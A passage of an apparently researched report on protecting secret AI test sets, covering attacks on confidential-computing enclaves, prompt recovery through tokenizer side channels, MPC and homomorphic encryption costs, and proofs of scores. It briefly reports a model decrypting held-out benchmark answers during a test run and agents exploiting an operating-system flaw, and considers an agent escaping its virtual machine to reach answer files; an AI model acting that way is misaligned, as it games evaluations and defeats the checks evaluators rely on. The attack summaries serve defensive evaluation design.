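The newer attacks exploit a trade-off in the design of server chips. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's original SGX for personal computers could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory and checked that nobody had tampered with it. To encrypt up to 1 TB, Intel gave up some of those protections. TEE.fail exploits the fact that the chip now produces the same encrypted output each time it writes the same data to the same place in memory. DDRop exploits the fact that the processor can't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. Intel told Chuang and colleagues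 that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

### When the attestation itself is false

Losing an attestation key does far more damage than losing the data on one machine. An attacker who can read one enclave's memory gets the questions and answers of the 1,000-question test only if the test is running on that machine, and only before the enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key. Tests on other machines stay safe.

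An attacker who has stolen an attestation key doesn't need an enclave. They can use an ordinary computer to sign a report containing the hashes of any program, including the one the evaluator and the developer agreed on. This report passes all the evaluator's checks, so the evaluator sends the 1,000 questions and answers to a machine whose owner can read them. The attacker could use the same key to fool every other evaluator who accepts it, until somebody notices and the manufacturer revokes its certificate. The attacker can also report any score they like, so the evaluator can't trust the result either.

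In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then use it to sign SGX and TDX reports for software that ran without any protection. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they recovered signing keys that belonged to a program inside a virtual machine, which is serious for that program but does not undermine attestation everywhere.

They also passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them run an unprotected web interface for a language model that still passed NVIDIA's check. They did not have to break into the GPU, because its report was genuine.

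None of the attacks described here reads data directly from a confidential GPU, but that is weak evidence that the GPUs are secure. *SpliTEE* (2026), which proposes a way to run language models privately on unprotected GPUs, notes that NVIDIA has published few specifications, so outsiders struggle to analyze the design. It adds that, according to some sources, the GPU's memory is not encrypted.

DDRop forges attestation by making the chip sign a false hash, without stealing a key. The forgery therefore works only on a machine with the device installed, whereas a stolen key works anywhere.

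Even a genuine attestation report may not protect an evaluator if an attacker redirects the test to another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that use attestation. An attacker can silently divert such a connection, so that the customer checks a genuine enclave but encrypts the data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include WhatsApp's private AI service. Trask and colleagues also tie the connection to the report, so their method would need testing against the same attack.

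### Attacks that need only control of the host

A cloud company can attack an enclave on one of its servers without physically opening the machine. Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need only a malicious hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against.

Some of these attacks defeat attestation. *RMPocalypse* (2025) switches a protected virtual machine into a debugging mode and bypasses attestation. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 100% success rate for Fabricked. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same by attacking the same part of the chip, the system that connects its components. This second attack on the same system suggests that fixing one flaw in something so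 complex may leave others.

Other attacks expose data without forging a report. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) obtained cryptographic keys and user passwords from protected virtual machines. *SKYFALL* recovers traces of a virtual machine's data from inside the processor (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, November 2026).

StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), an announcement by the German security institute that discovered the attack, explains that it bypasses the protection by interfering with programs as they run, rather than by reading the virtual machine's memory. OODA Loop's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* reports that the results include recovering encryption keys and getting past login checks. Such interference threatens an evaluator's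 score as well as the answers, and the hashes would not necessarily reveal that an attacker had altered a running grader.

Updates can fix some of these flaws, but an evaluator has to check AMD's bulletin on each one to see which versions are safe. Some protections also need newer hardware. AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which should stop software attacks like Heracles. This protection did not stop TEE.fail, which uses a device that reads the memory traffic directly.

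Most of the recent host-only attacks on Intel's TDX are side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. In one kind, the host runs an enclave one instruction at a time and observes what each step does. Intel introduced a stronger defense against this in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, the trusted software that manages the enclaves. *TDXploit* then found a flaw in the defense that made these attacks more accurate than they had been without the defense. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 notes that earlier reviews had also found vulnerabilities in the TDX module itself.

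### Reading a model's prompts from outside

The side channel with the clearest consequences for testing is aimed at the text a language model receives. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran models inside TDX and tried to recover users' prompts from the host. They needed full control of the hypervisor but no physical access, and they never read the encrypted memory.

The leak occurs during tokenization, when a program splits a prompt into tokens and looks up a number for each one. The lookups use different parts of memory for different words, and the host can observe this pattern. From a single recording, the researchers reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Google's Gemma 3. All three Intel server processors they tested were vulnerable. Hornetz and colleagues point out that a confidential GPU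 does not prevent this leak, because tokenization happens on the main processor before the GPU starts work.

At that level of accuracy, someone could probably reconstruct most of the 1,000 questions well enough to answer them or train a model on them. The held-out answers may be safer, since an exact-match grader never has to give them to a model. But a judging model usually receives the reference answer in its prompt, so a tokenizer in the same kind of enclave would process that answer too. The published experiments covered users' prompts, not grading.

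The researchers tested under favorable conditions. Each virtual machine had one virtual processor, and they fixed the processor's speed to reduce noise. A busy server might give less accurate results, although a malicious host could arrange some of these conditions.

This leak can be fixed in software, unlike the weaknesses in memory encryption. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory use looks the same for any text, and found the slowdown acceptable. They also suggest running a monitor inside the enclave to detect the unusual activity the attack causes. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks if it follows the company's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) describes these side channels as known and outside SEV-SNP's scope, and also advises developers not to let memory use depend on secrets.

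A safe tokenizer closes only one leak. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, reports that nobody has systematically studied leaks from several other parts of a language model running inside an enclave. These include the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, and the stored results that the model reuses as it writes. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that attestation shows which software is running but doesn't limit what that software leaks through side channels.

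### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to stop physical attacks, though they do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack does not change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* took the same position on Battering RAM. Both companies expect the data center to keep intruders away from the servers.

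Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the data center's operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a computer at home if it passes attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that a short visit is a realistic threat. They suggest that a technician or contractor might install the device, someone might plant it while the server is in transit, or a government might compel access.

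The chipmakers' position makes sense for a bank that trusts the security of its cloud company's building and mainly fears hackers. It is much less useful to an evaluator who wants to keep test questions secret from the company that owns the building.

Researchers who design AI evaluations have sometimes assumed more protection than the chipmakers offer. Schnabl and colleagues write that enclaves encrypt memory to thwart even physical attacks. Trask and colleagues state that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, and could not forge an attestation report. TEE.fail contradicted both statements in October 2025, ten months before Google announced the first pilots. Such attacks also weaken the assumption that a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker, since an operator with the right equipment could act alone.

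### Who could attack a test

A cloud company controls the host and has physical access, so it could in principle use any of these attacks. One dishonest employee might not be able to, because TEE.fail and DDRop both need control of the host's software as well as a device in the server. A technician who could install the device would also need administrator rights or an accomplice who has them.

A developer that hosts the test on its own hardware has both kinds of access and a direct interest in learning the questions. It can also choose the server and prepare it long before the evaluator connects. This is the worst case for an evaluator, and a test in the developer's own cloud, like the 2026 pilot, comes close to it.

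If the evaluator owns the machine, the developer's weights are at risk instead. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts a model's weights through a side channel.

An agent with only software access is much less of a threat to the enclave itself. The attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP described here require control of the host or a person at the server, and an agent inside a protected virtual machine has neither. It would first have to break out of the virtual machine and take over the host. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the core of an operating system in July 2026, so evaluators can't rule this out. An answer file in the agent's own virtual machine would still be an easier target.

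Side channels are a bigger concern when a model runs outside an enclave. In *I Know What You Said* (2025), researchers recovered a language model's text through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same computer share. With a popular program for running models, the recovered text was on average 94.8% similar to the model's output and 82.7% similar to its input. The experiments did not involve an agent under test, but if a judging model's prompts contain held-out answers, they are a good reason to run that model on a different machine from the agent.

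### What an evaluator can check

The easiest protection is to require recent firmware, the chip's built-in software. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip ties its firmware version to the key that signs the attestation report, so a machine cannot report a newer version than it has. The evaluator can refuse to send the test to any machine whose firmware is older than a chosen version. This protects against flaws that the manufacturer has repaired, but not against Battering RAM or TEE.fail, for which no update exists. If an attacker has stolen an attestation key, the version number in the report may be false too.

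An evaluator can also ask how the software handles prompts, particularly whether the tokenizer hides its memory use. Hornetz and colleagues notified Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies about TDXRay in November 2025, so developers have had time to respond. If the tokenizer is in code that both sides can read, the evaluator can check the answer by reading it. If the developer keeps that code secret, as with some of Gemini's code in the pilot, the evaluator has to trust the developer's answer.

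For physical attacks, a machine's location matters more than its software. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave operators have begun to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. This makes it harder to use a stolen key on a computer in a home or office. A stricter option is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. A key stolen from any other processor would then be useless, even if its signature was valid.

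Both measures depend on the people who run the approved site, so they can't protect an evaluator from those people. A remote evaluator also can't see whether someone has attached a device to the memory. A cloud company with no stake in the model would have less reason to steal the questions than the model's developer, but the evaluator would still have to trust its staff and its physical security.

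## Computing the score on data nobody can read

An enclave works on plaintext, so an evaluator who uses one has to trust the chip and everyone who can touch the server. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption let each side keep its plaintext on its own machine. Their security depends on mathematics instead of hardware, but they are much slower, and so far they have worked only with fairly small models.

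### How two computers share a secret calculation

In an MPC test, the developer holds the weights, the evaluator holds the questions and answers, and both know the calculation they will run, including the model's architecture. A common way to hide the data is secret sharing, which splits each number into two random-looking parts, called shares, and gives one to each computer.

Suppose the computers keep only the last two digits of every number. The developer has a weight w = 7 and splits it into 62 and 45, since 62 + 45 = 107, which becomes 07. The developer keeps 62 and sends 45 to the evaluator. The evaluator converts a question into numbers, one of which is x = 3, splits this into 85 and 18, keeps 85 and sends 18 to the developer. To add the two secrets, each computer adds the shares it holds. The developer gets 62 + 18 = 80, and the evaluator gets 45 + 85 = 130, which becomes 30. Adding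 these results gives 110, which becomes 10, the sum of 7 and 3. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, since 45 could be a share of any weight.

Multiplication takes some preparation. The computers need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They then tell each other d = w − a and e = x − b, which look random because a and b are random. The product they want is

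w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

and each computer can work out its own share of the right-hand side. With a = 58 and b = 91, c ends in 78, d is 49 and e is 12. The right-hand side comes to 5,821, which ends in 21, or 7 × 3.

A language model consists mostly of such multiplications and additions, but it also has other steps, such as turning a list of numbers into probabilities. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models on hidden data. According to the review, these other steps take little computation on an ordinary computer, but under MPC they require several rounds of messages and account for most of the overhead.

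When the model finishes, its responses exist only as shares. The computers compare them with the answers in the same way and combine only the shares of the agreed result, such as the total of 640 correct answers. No machine outside the evaluator's control ever holds a readable answer, so even a model that searched the developer's computer would not find one.

### Running a model on encrypted questions

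With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts the questions, sends them to the developer and keeps the key. The developer runs the model on the encrypted questions and returns encrypted responses, which only the evaluator can read. The two computers don't have to exchange messages while the model runs. If the evaluator decrypts and grades the responses on its own machine, the correct answers never leave that machine, and the grader can use any kind of comparison.

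The drawback is the amount of computation. Encrypted data takes up far more space than plaintext, and a computer can multiply it only a limited number of times before the data needs a slow refreshing step called bootstrapping. The usual schemes for language models also support only addition and multiplication, so programmers have to approximate other operations.

Because of these approximations, the encrypted model used in a test may not behave exactly like the original. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems, covering both MPC and homomorphic encryption. Of these, 40 approximate the model's calculations, 14 change its architecture, and only seven reproduce it exactly. A score from one of the others is for a slightly different model from the one the developer offers to customers.

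### Parties who follow the rules and parties who cheat

Most of these systems assume that both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn whatever they can from the messages they receive. A malicious party may send anything, so a malicious developer could alter its messages to raise the score or extract information about the questions. Some protocols withstand this, but they need substantially more computing resources. Das and colleagues count 55 systems that assume semi-honest parties, four that allow for malicious ones, and three whose assumptions are unclear.

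The weaker assumption is enough if the evaluator mainly worries about questions accidentally ending up in training data, because a developer who follows the protocol never receives them. It is much less reassuring if the developer has a strong interest in a high score.

Even a protocol that withstands malicious parties accepts whatever data they put in. A developer could enter the weights of a model it had tuned for the test instead of the one it sells. Catching this requires additional tools, such as commitments or zero-knowledge proofs.

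Some MPC protocols also rely on an additional party who colludes with neither side. Das and colleagues list Sigma, the MPC software behind the measurements in *TRUCE*, among the systems that do. An evaluator using Sigma would have to find such a party and trust it, although Rajore and colleagues describe MPC as a way to compute without trusting anyone.

### What TRUCE measured

*TRUCE* (2024) remains the clearest published attempt to apply MPC to AI testing. On its platform, a developer and the owner of a private test agree on one of five arrangements: trusting the developer, the test's owner or a third party with the plaintext, or using an enclave or MPC. The result then goes to a public leaderboard.

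For the MPC measurements, Rajore and colleagues gave each party a cloud machine with one H100 and connected the two machines at 24 gigabits per second. For comparison, they ran the same models on a single machine, first without protection and then with the GPU in its confidential mode. The times are averages over ten samples, and each sample for a language model was 100 tokens long:

| Model and test | Items in the test | Seconds per item, unprotected | Seconds per item, enclave | Seconds per item, MPC | Data sent per item, MPC |
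|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 15 GB |
| Llama2-7B on LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 39 GB |
| VGG16 (images) on ImageNet-1k | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 0.3 GB |

For Llama2-7B, the enclave was about 1% slower than unprotected computation, and MPC was about 230 times slower. At these speeds, the 5,153 items of LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict a missing word, would take under five minutes without protection and about 17 and a half hours with MPC. The two machines running MPC would exchange about 199,000 GB of data.

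The slowdowns in the table depend as much on the speed of the ordinary computation as on the speed of MPC. Airavata and Llama2-7B took almost the same time under MPC, but Airavata was about six times as fast without it, so its slowdown was larger, at about 1,460 times.

Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of MPC tractable, which is fair for a short-answer test on machines with a fast connection. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, sending 39 GB would take between two and a half and five minutes, depending on how evenly the traffic was split between the two directions. The whole test would take at least nine days. A developer and an evaluator could avoid this delay by renting machines in the same data center.

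### What larger models cost in 2026

Newer systems are faster, but MPC and homomorphic encryption are still impractical for leading models. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut Sigma's time for a 128-token input from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds, and the data sent from 2.8 to 2.4 GB, on BERT-large, an older language model with about a third of a billion parameters. But each input also needs its own set of keys, prepared in advance, and *FuseFSS* only reduced the size of each set from 49 to 37 GB, so 1,000 questions would need 37,000 GB of keys. The totals in *TRUCE* probably leave out such keys, since 0.8 GB per item for BERT-Base is far too little to include them.

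*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) presents Themis, which runs an eight-billion-parameter model under homomorphic encryption on one H100. With a 128-token input, Themis was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system, THOR, which took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware, so Themis took about 366 seconds. In *TRUCE*, an ordinary H100 processed a slightly smaller model in 0.053 seconds, so the slowdown is several thousandfold. This fits a review cited by Das and colleagues, which puts the slowdown at roughly 10,000-fold.

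The table applies these figures to a test with 1,000 questions, each short enough to fit in one input and answerable with a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option:

| Method | Model | Time per question | Time for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, FuseFSS | BERT-large | 3.0 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MPC, TRUCE | Llama2-7B | 12.3 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, Themis | Llama-3-8B | About 6 minutes | 4.2 days |
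| Projection by Das and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | Minutes to hours | Days to months |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the hardware, networks and security assumptions vary. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems and found only one pair whose results were reported under the same conditions.

Longer responses take far more time, since a language model runs another pass for every token it writes. If each of the 1,000 responses had 100 tokens and each token took one minute, the test would take 69 days. The BrowseComp run in which Claude Opus 4.6 first decrypted the answers used about 30 million tokens, which would take 57 years at that speed.

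The largest model that Das and colleagues found running under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. That record was set in 2024 and still stood when they finished collecting papers in July 2026. The largest commercial models have more than a trillion parameters. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads homomorphic encryption across several GPUs but still describes it as needing a lot of computation and memory. For now, a realistic test would use a model of up to about 13 billion parameters, short questions and very short answers. That size limit excludes the models whose developers have the most reason to keep their weights secret.

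### Protecting only the comparison

Running the whole model under encryption takes a lot of computation, but it is necessary only if the developer must not see the questions. If the developer may see them, the model can run normally, and only the comparison between its response and the answer might need protection. The comparison involves a few words or numbers instead of billions of weights, so encrypting it should take far less computation.

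*TRUCE* doesn't offer this option, and apparently no published AI evaluation does. One reason may be that evaluators seldom need it. In a normal test through an API, the evaluator receives the responses and compares them with the answers on its own machine. A protected comparison would help only if the evaluator must not see the responses, or if the grader must not see the answers.

Comparisons that take more steps are harder under MPC or homomorphic encryption. Checking whether a response is exactly "tungsten" means testing two short strings for equality, which is easy under MPC. Checking that a number is within a tolerance is one of the awkward steps under homomorphic encryption, but it adds little computation when each question has only one number to check.

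Free text is much harder to score because the judging model would have to run under encryption too. A judge the size of Llama2-7B would add 12 seconds per response under MPC, and only if the response, reference answer and instructions fit into 100 tokens in total. Evaluators generally want a more capable judge.

Code is hard for a different reason. The two computers have to agree in advance on every step of an MPC calculation, and the steps can't depend on secret data, or their number and order would reveal something about it. An agent's program may loop an unpredictable number of times, open files or start other programs. To grade the ABS task from DeepSWE this way, the parties would have to convert the modified interpreter into a fixed series of arithmetic operations, long enough for the slowest case.

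Free text and code become easy to grade again if the protocol reveals the model's response to the evaluator, who can grade it in plaintext on a separate machine. Agents raise a further problem because they have to act during the test. An ordinary website or computer can only carry out a web search or shell command that is in plaintext, so whoever runs it can see part of what the agent is working on. None of the systems described here was built for agents with such tools.

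### Whether the cryptography holds

With MPC and homomorphic encryption, the evaluator does not have to trust hardware, but both methods are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in well-known cryptography, so it matters which problems each method depends on.

Rajore and colleagues name AES-128, a widely used cipher, as an example of what an attacker would have to break to defeat their MPC system. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a better attack on a reduced version of AES. The attack applies to AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The full cipher has ten rounds, so the result doesn't break the cipher that MPC uses. The same research significantly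 weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that neither method needs.

In November, Google DeepMind announced two cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA, an old form of public-key encryption and signatures. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The calculations in MPC and homomorphic encryption don't rely on RSA. The computers might use RSA to identify each other when they connect, but a current system should already have longer keys.

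The most closely related findings concern homomorphic encryption. The homomorphic schemes used to run language models depend on Ring-LWE, a mathematical problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ring-LWE uses lattices with extra algebraic structure to make the calculations more efficient. On November 30, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found with AI, that exploits this structure.

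A group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the degree, which measures the size of each structured block, k is the rank, which roughly counts the blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But the actual cost is enormous. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards based on related lattices. The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers.

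In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) initially concluded that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but saw no imminent danger. After reading the paper, Aaronson added a qualification, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*: the amount of computation needed also grows exponentially with the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part of the algorithm.

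Homomorphic encryption could be more exposed than the standards because it can use a much higher degree. CIRG explains that the new algorithm's advantage grows with the degree, and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and increase the rank for more security. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text with Llama-3-8B under homomorphic encryption, uses a degree of 65,536. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) writes that the attack requires extremely large degrees, but he discusses only standards with degrees up to 1,024, and CIRG doesn't discuss homomorphic encryption either. Ryan also notes that other settings have a large effect on whether an attack succeeds, so the degree alone doesn't determine whether homomorphic encryption is more exposed.

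There is also a theoretical attack that works on ordinary computers against certain forms of Ring-LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a paper written largely by ChatGPT, derives the attack. It depends on another recent result being correct, and the paper does not claim a practical attack.

None of this lets a developer read encrypted questions today. But a developer could keep the encrypted data and try to decrypt it when better attacks or quantum computers are available. This could matter for questions about biological weapons, though hardly for a test that will be obsolete in two years. Unstructured lattices would be a more cautious choice, and CIRG considers Anthropic's other findings evidence for the security of such lattices. But they are less efficient, and homomorphic encryption is already very slow.

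Before the lattice paper came out, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed, posted a hash of its title to prove later that he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono recovered the title without breaking the hash, by using the AI models Gemini and Fable to guess plausible wordings. The title has 16 words, so a hash may not protect even a long answer if a model can predict how the author would phrase it.

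The most serious findings may still be secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

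The companies advise moving to post-quantum cryptography faster, which suggests that the problem lies in the older public-key systems it replaces. If so, the connections that carry an evaluator's test and the signatures that identify the parties would be at greater risk than the encrypted calculation. Homomorphic encryption belongs to the same mathematical family as the main post-quantum standards, but the statement clears only the standards. It doesn't mention AES or MPC.

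*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Stress-testing works best when outsiders can see which systems failed. Until the companies or the government name the failed systems, an evaluator can't check whether a particular setup uses one.

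## Checking hidden answers and reported scores

Every method so far protects the evaluator's secrets, so outsiders have to take the results on trust. Suppose an evaluator keeps 1,000 answers secret and reports that a model got 640 of them right. A reader can't tell whether the hidden answers were correct, whether the evaluator changed some of them after seeing the model's outputs, or whether the grader counted 640 matches.

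Evaluators sometimes have a stake in the result. Truong and colleagues warn that companies that create benchmarks, test models and sell access or advice might shape a test to favor paying clients. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) point to FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded.

### Fixing the answers before the test

A commitment prevents later changes. For the question about the metal with the highest melting point, it works like this:

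1. Before the test, the evaluator joins the question, the answer "tungsten" and a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash.
2. The model takes the test, and the evaluator reports a score.
3. The evaluator publishes the answer and the random number. Anyone can now hash them with the question and compare the result with the hash from step 1.

If the evaluator had switched the answer to "osmium" after step 1, the hashes would differ. To hide the switch, the evaluator would have to find a random number that gives the original hash when combined with "osmium", which nobody can feasibly do. After this check, the answer is no longer held out, because the evaluator has revealed it.

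The commitment does not show that the answer was right. An evaluator who committed to "osmium" could still open the commitment, and every model that correctly said "tungsten" would have lost a mark. The commitment also does not show that the grader used the committed answers.

Pardasani and Singh want to use commitments for the scores that judging models award, because a judge may favor a response when its author is named. They had seven models score responses to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote each one. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B's responses an average of 1.56 points higher when the name was included, but this result comes from only nine comparisons. They also tested dozens of pairings of judge and author, so chance probably explains some of the differences they found.

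In their protocol, the judge's software hashes the score with a secret random number and records the hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. The other side reveals which model wrote the response only after the hash is recorded, and the judge's software then publishes the score and the random number. The ledger proves that the judge had settled on a score before the model's name was officially announced, but not that nobody had told the judge the name earlier.

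### Finding wrong answers

Mistakes are easier to find in a public test, because anyone who doubts an answer can look at it. In one public benchmark, for example, the SplitBench researchers found a reference solution that failed its own tests, and in another they found a grader that counted crashed tests as passes. Truong and colleagues add that openness lets researchers challenge a benchmark's assumptions and study why models fail. Their example of a fully open benchmark is Stanford's HELM, which publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring, but this also exposes it to contamination.

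Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private and publishing the test's design, meaning what it should measure and the evidence that it does so. Their precedent is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outside specialists also monitor how individual questions perform. Readers can't find wrong answers in the answer key from the published design alone, so someone with access to the questions has to check for them.

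Rajore and colleagues describe how an auditor could check a private test while reading only part of it. The auditor picks k questions at random, the evaluator hands over those questions with their answers, and the auditor examines each one. If a share α of the whole test is good, then

chance that all k questions pass ≈ αᵏ

With α = 0.95 and k = 100, the chance is about 0.006. An auditor who finds no fault in 100 questions can therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% of the questions are good. The method is much worse at catching rare mistakes. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 100 misses all of them more than a third of the time. For a test with 1,000 questions, the auditor would have to read about 400 to reduce that risk to 0.6%.

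A dishonest evaluator could defeat this procedure by correcting the chosen questions before handing them over, so Rajore and colleagues have the evaluator commit to every question and answer before the auditor chooses. The evaluator could still show the auditor a good test and then use a worse one on the models. To prevent this, the evaluator gives auditors and developers the same commitments, and later proves in zero knowledge that it ran the test it had committed to. An enclave makes this proof unnecessary, because the program inside can open the commitments and test the models on their contents.

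The auditor in this scheme judges questions one at a time, so would not notice if many were near-duplicates or if most came from one subject. To check for this, Rajore and colleagues suggest running the auditor's program on the whole test inside an enclave or under MPC, so that the auditor learns only whether the test passed. They report no trials of these audits and acknowledge that an audit may miss problems.

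An evaluator can also publish part of the test. Vals AI's *proof bench*, a test of formal mathematics, has 100 public problems and 100 private ones. Readers can look for errors in the public half, but it is a fair sample of the private half only if the evaluator divided the problems at random. If so, a public half this large is strong evidence about the private half. For example, if five of the 200 problems had errors, a random split would put all five in the private half only about 3% of the time. However, the evaluator gives up half of the problems, because developers can train on them once they are public.

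### Proving a score

Even a test with perfect answers can have a false score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, considered a developer who keeps a model's weights secret and claims a high score on a public test. Outsiders can't rerun the test, so the developer could simply invent the number. South and colleagues used zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that a reader can check without exchanging messages with whoever made them. The procedure has four steps:

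1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed series of arithmetic steps that the proof system can handle.
2. The developer runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
3. For each question, the developer generates a proof that a model whose weights have a certain hash turns this input into this output.
4. The developer publishes the proofs. Readers check them, confirm that the hash is always the same, and compare the outputs with the correct answers.

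Readers learn the model's general architecture but not its weights. They also see every output, which some developers would rather keep private. The developer can make a further proof that reveals only the total, but this takes more computation.

Even a correct total score leaves out useful information. South and colleagues mention facial recognition systems that were much more accurate on white and male faces, which a single accuracy figure would not show. On *proof bench*, Vals AI found that DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored near the bottom because it rarely submitted anything.

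After the test, a customer can also pick a response and demand a proof that it came from a model whose weights have the same hash as the tested model's. This makes it risky for a developer to test one model and sell another.

South and colleagues also discuss hiding the test. The developer would publish a hash of the questions and answers and prove a score on them. They concede that such a score means nothing by itself, because readers don't know what the model was tested on, and suggest adding proofs of particular facts about the test. Whoever makes the proof needs the weights and the test in plaintext, so if the developer and the evaluator each have something to hide, they still need an enclave or MPC.

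The proof also doesn't show how the model achieved its score. South and colleagues point out that a developer could tune a model to the benchmark and then prove its score truthfully. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses this by having the developer commit to a finished model before the auditor issues the challenge. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the developer runs a statistical test of whether a text was probably in the training data, then proves the result without revealing the model. The developer needs the text to run the test, so an evaluator can't use the test for questions that are still secret.

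The system that South and colleagues built was too slow for all but tiny models. These are some of their measurements:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of network for sequences | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 219 GB |
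| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 2.4 minutes | 16 GB |

The time needed to make a proof depends on how many operations the model performs, which is why nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as an image generator with four times as many parameters. Checking the nanoGPT proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so nanoGPT's proofs for 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days if the developer made them one after another, although several machines could share the work. Memory was an even tighter limit, because the machine has to hold the proving key, a large file used to make the proofs.

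### What proofs cost in 2025 and 2026

Systems designed for language models are much faster. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), a 2024 system called zkLLM could prove an output of a model with 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. *Sable* also reports that zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves an output of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2 is hundreds of times the size of the nanoGPT model above.

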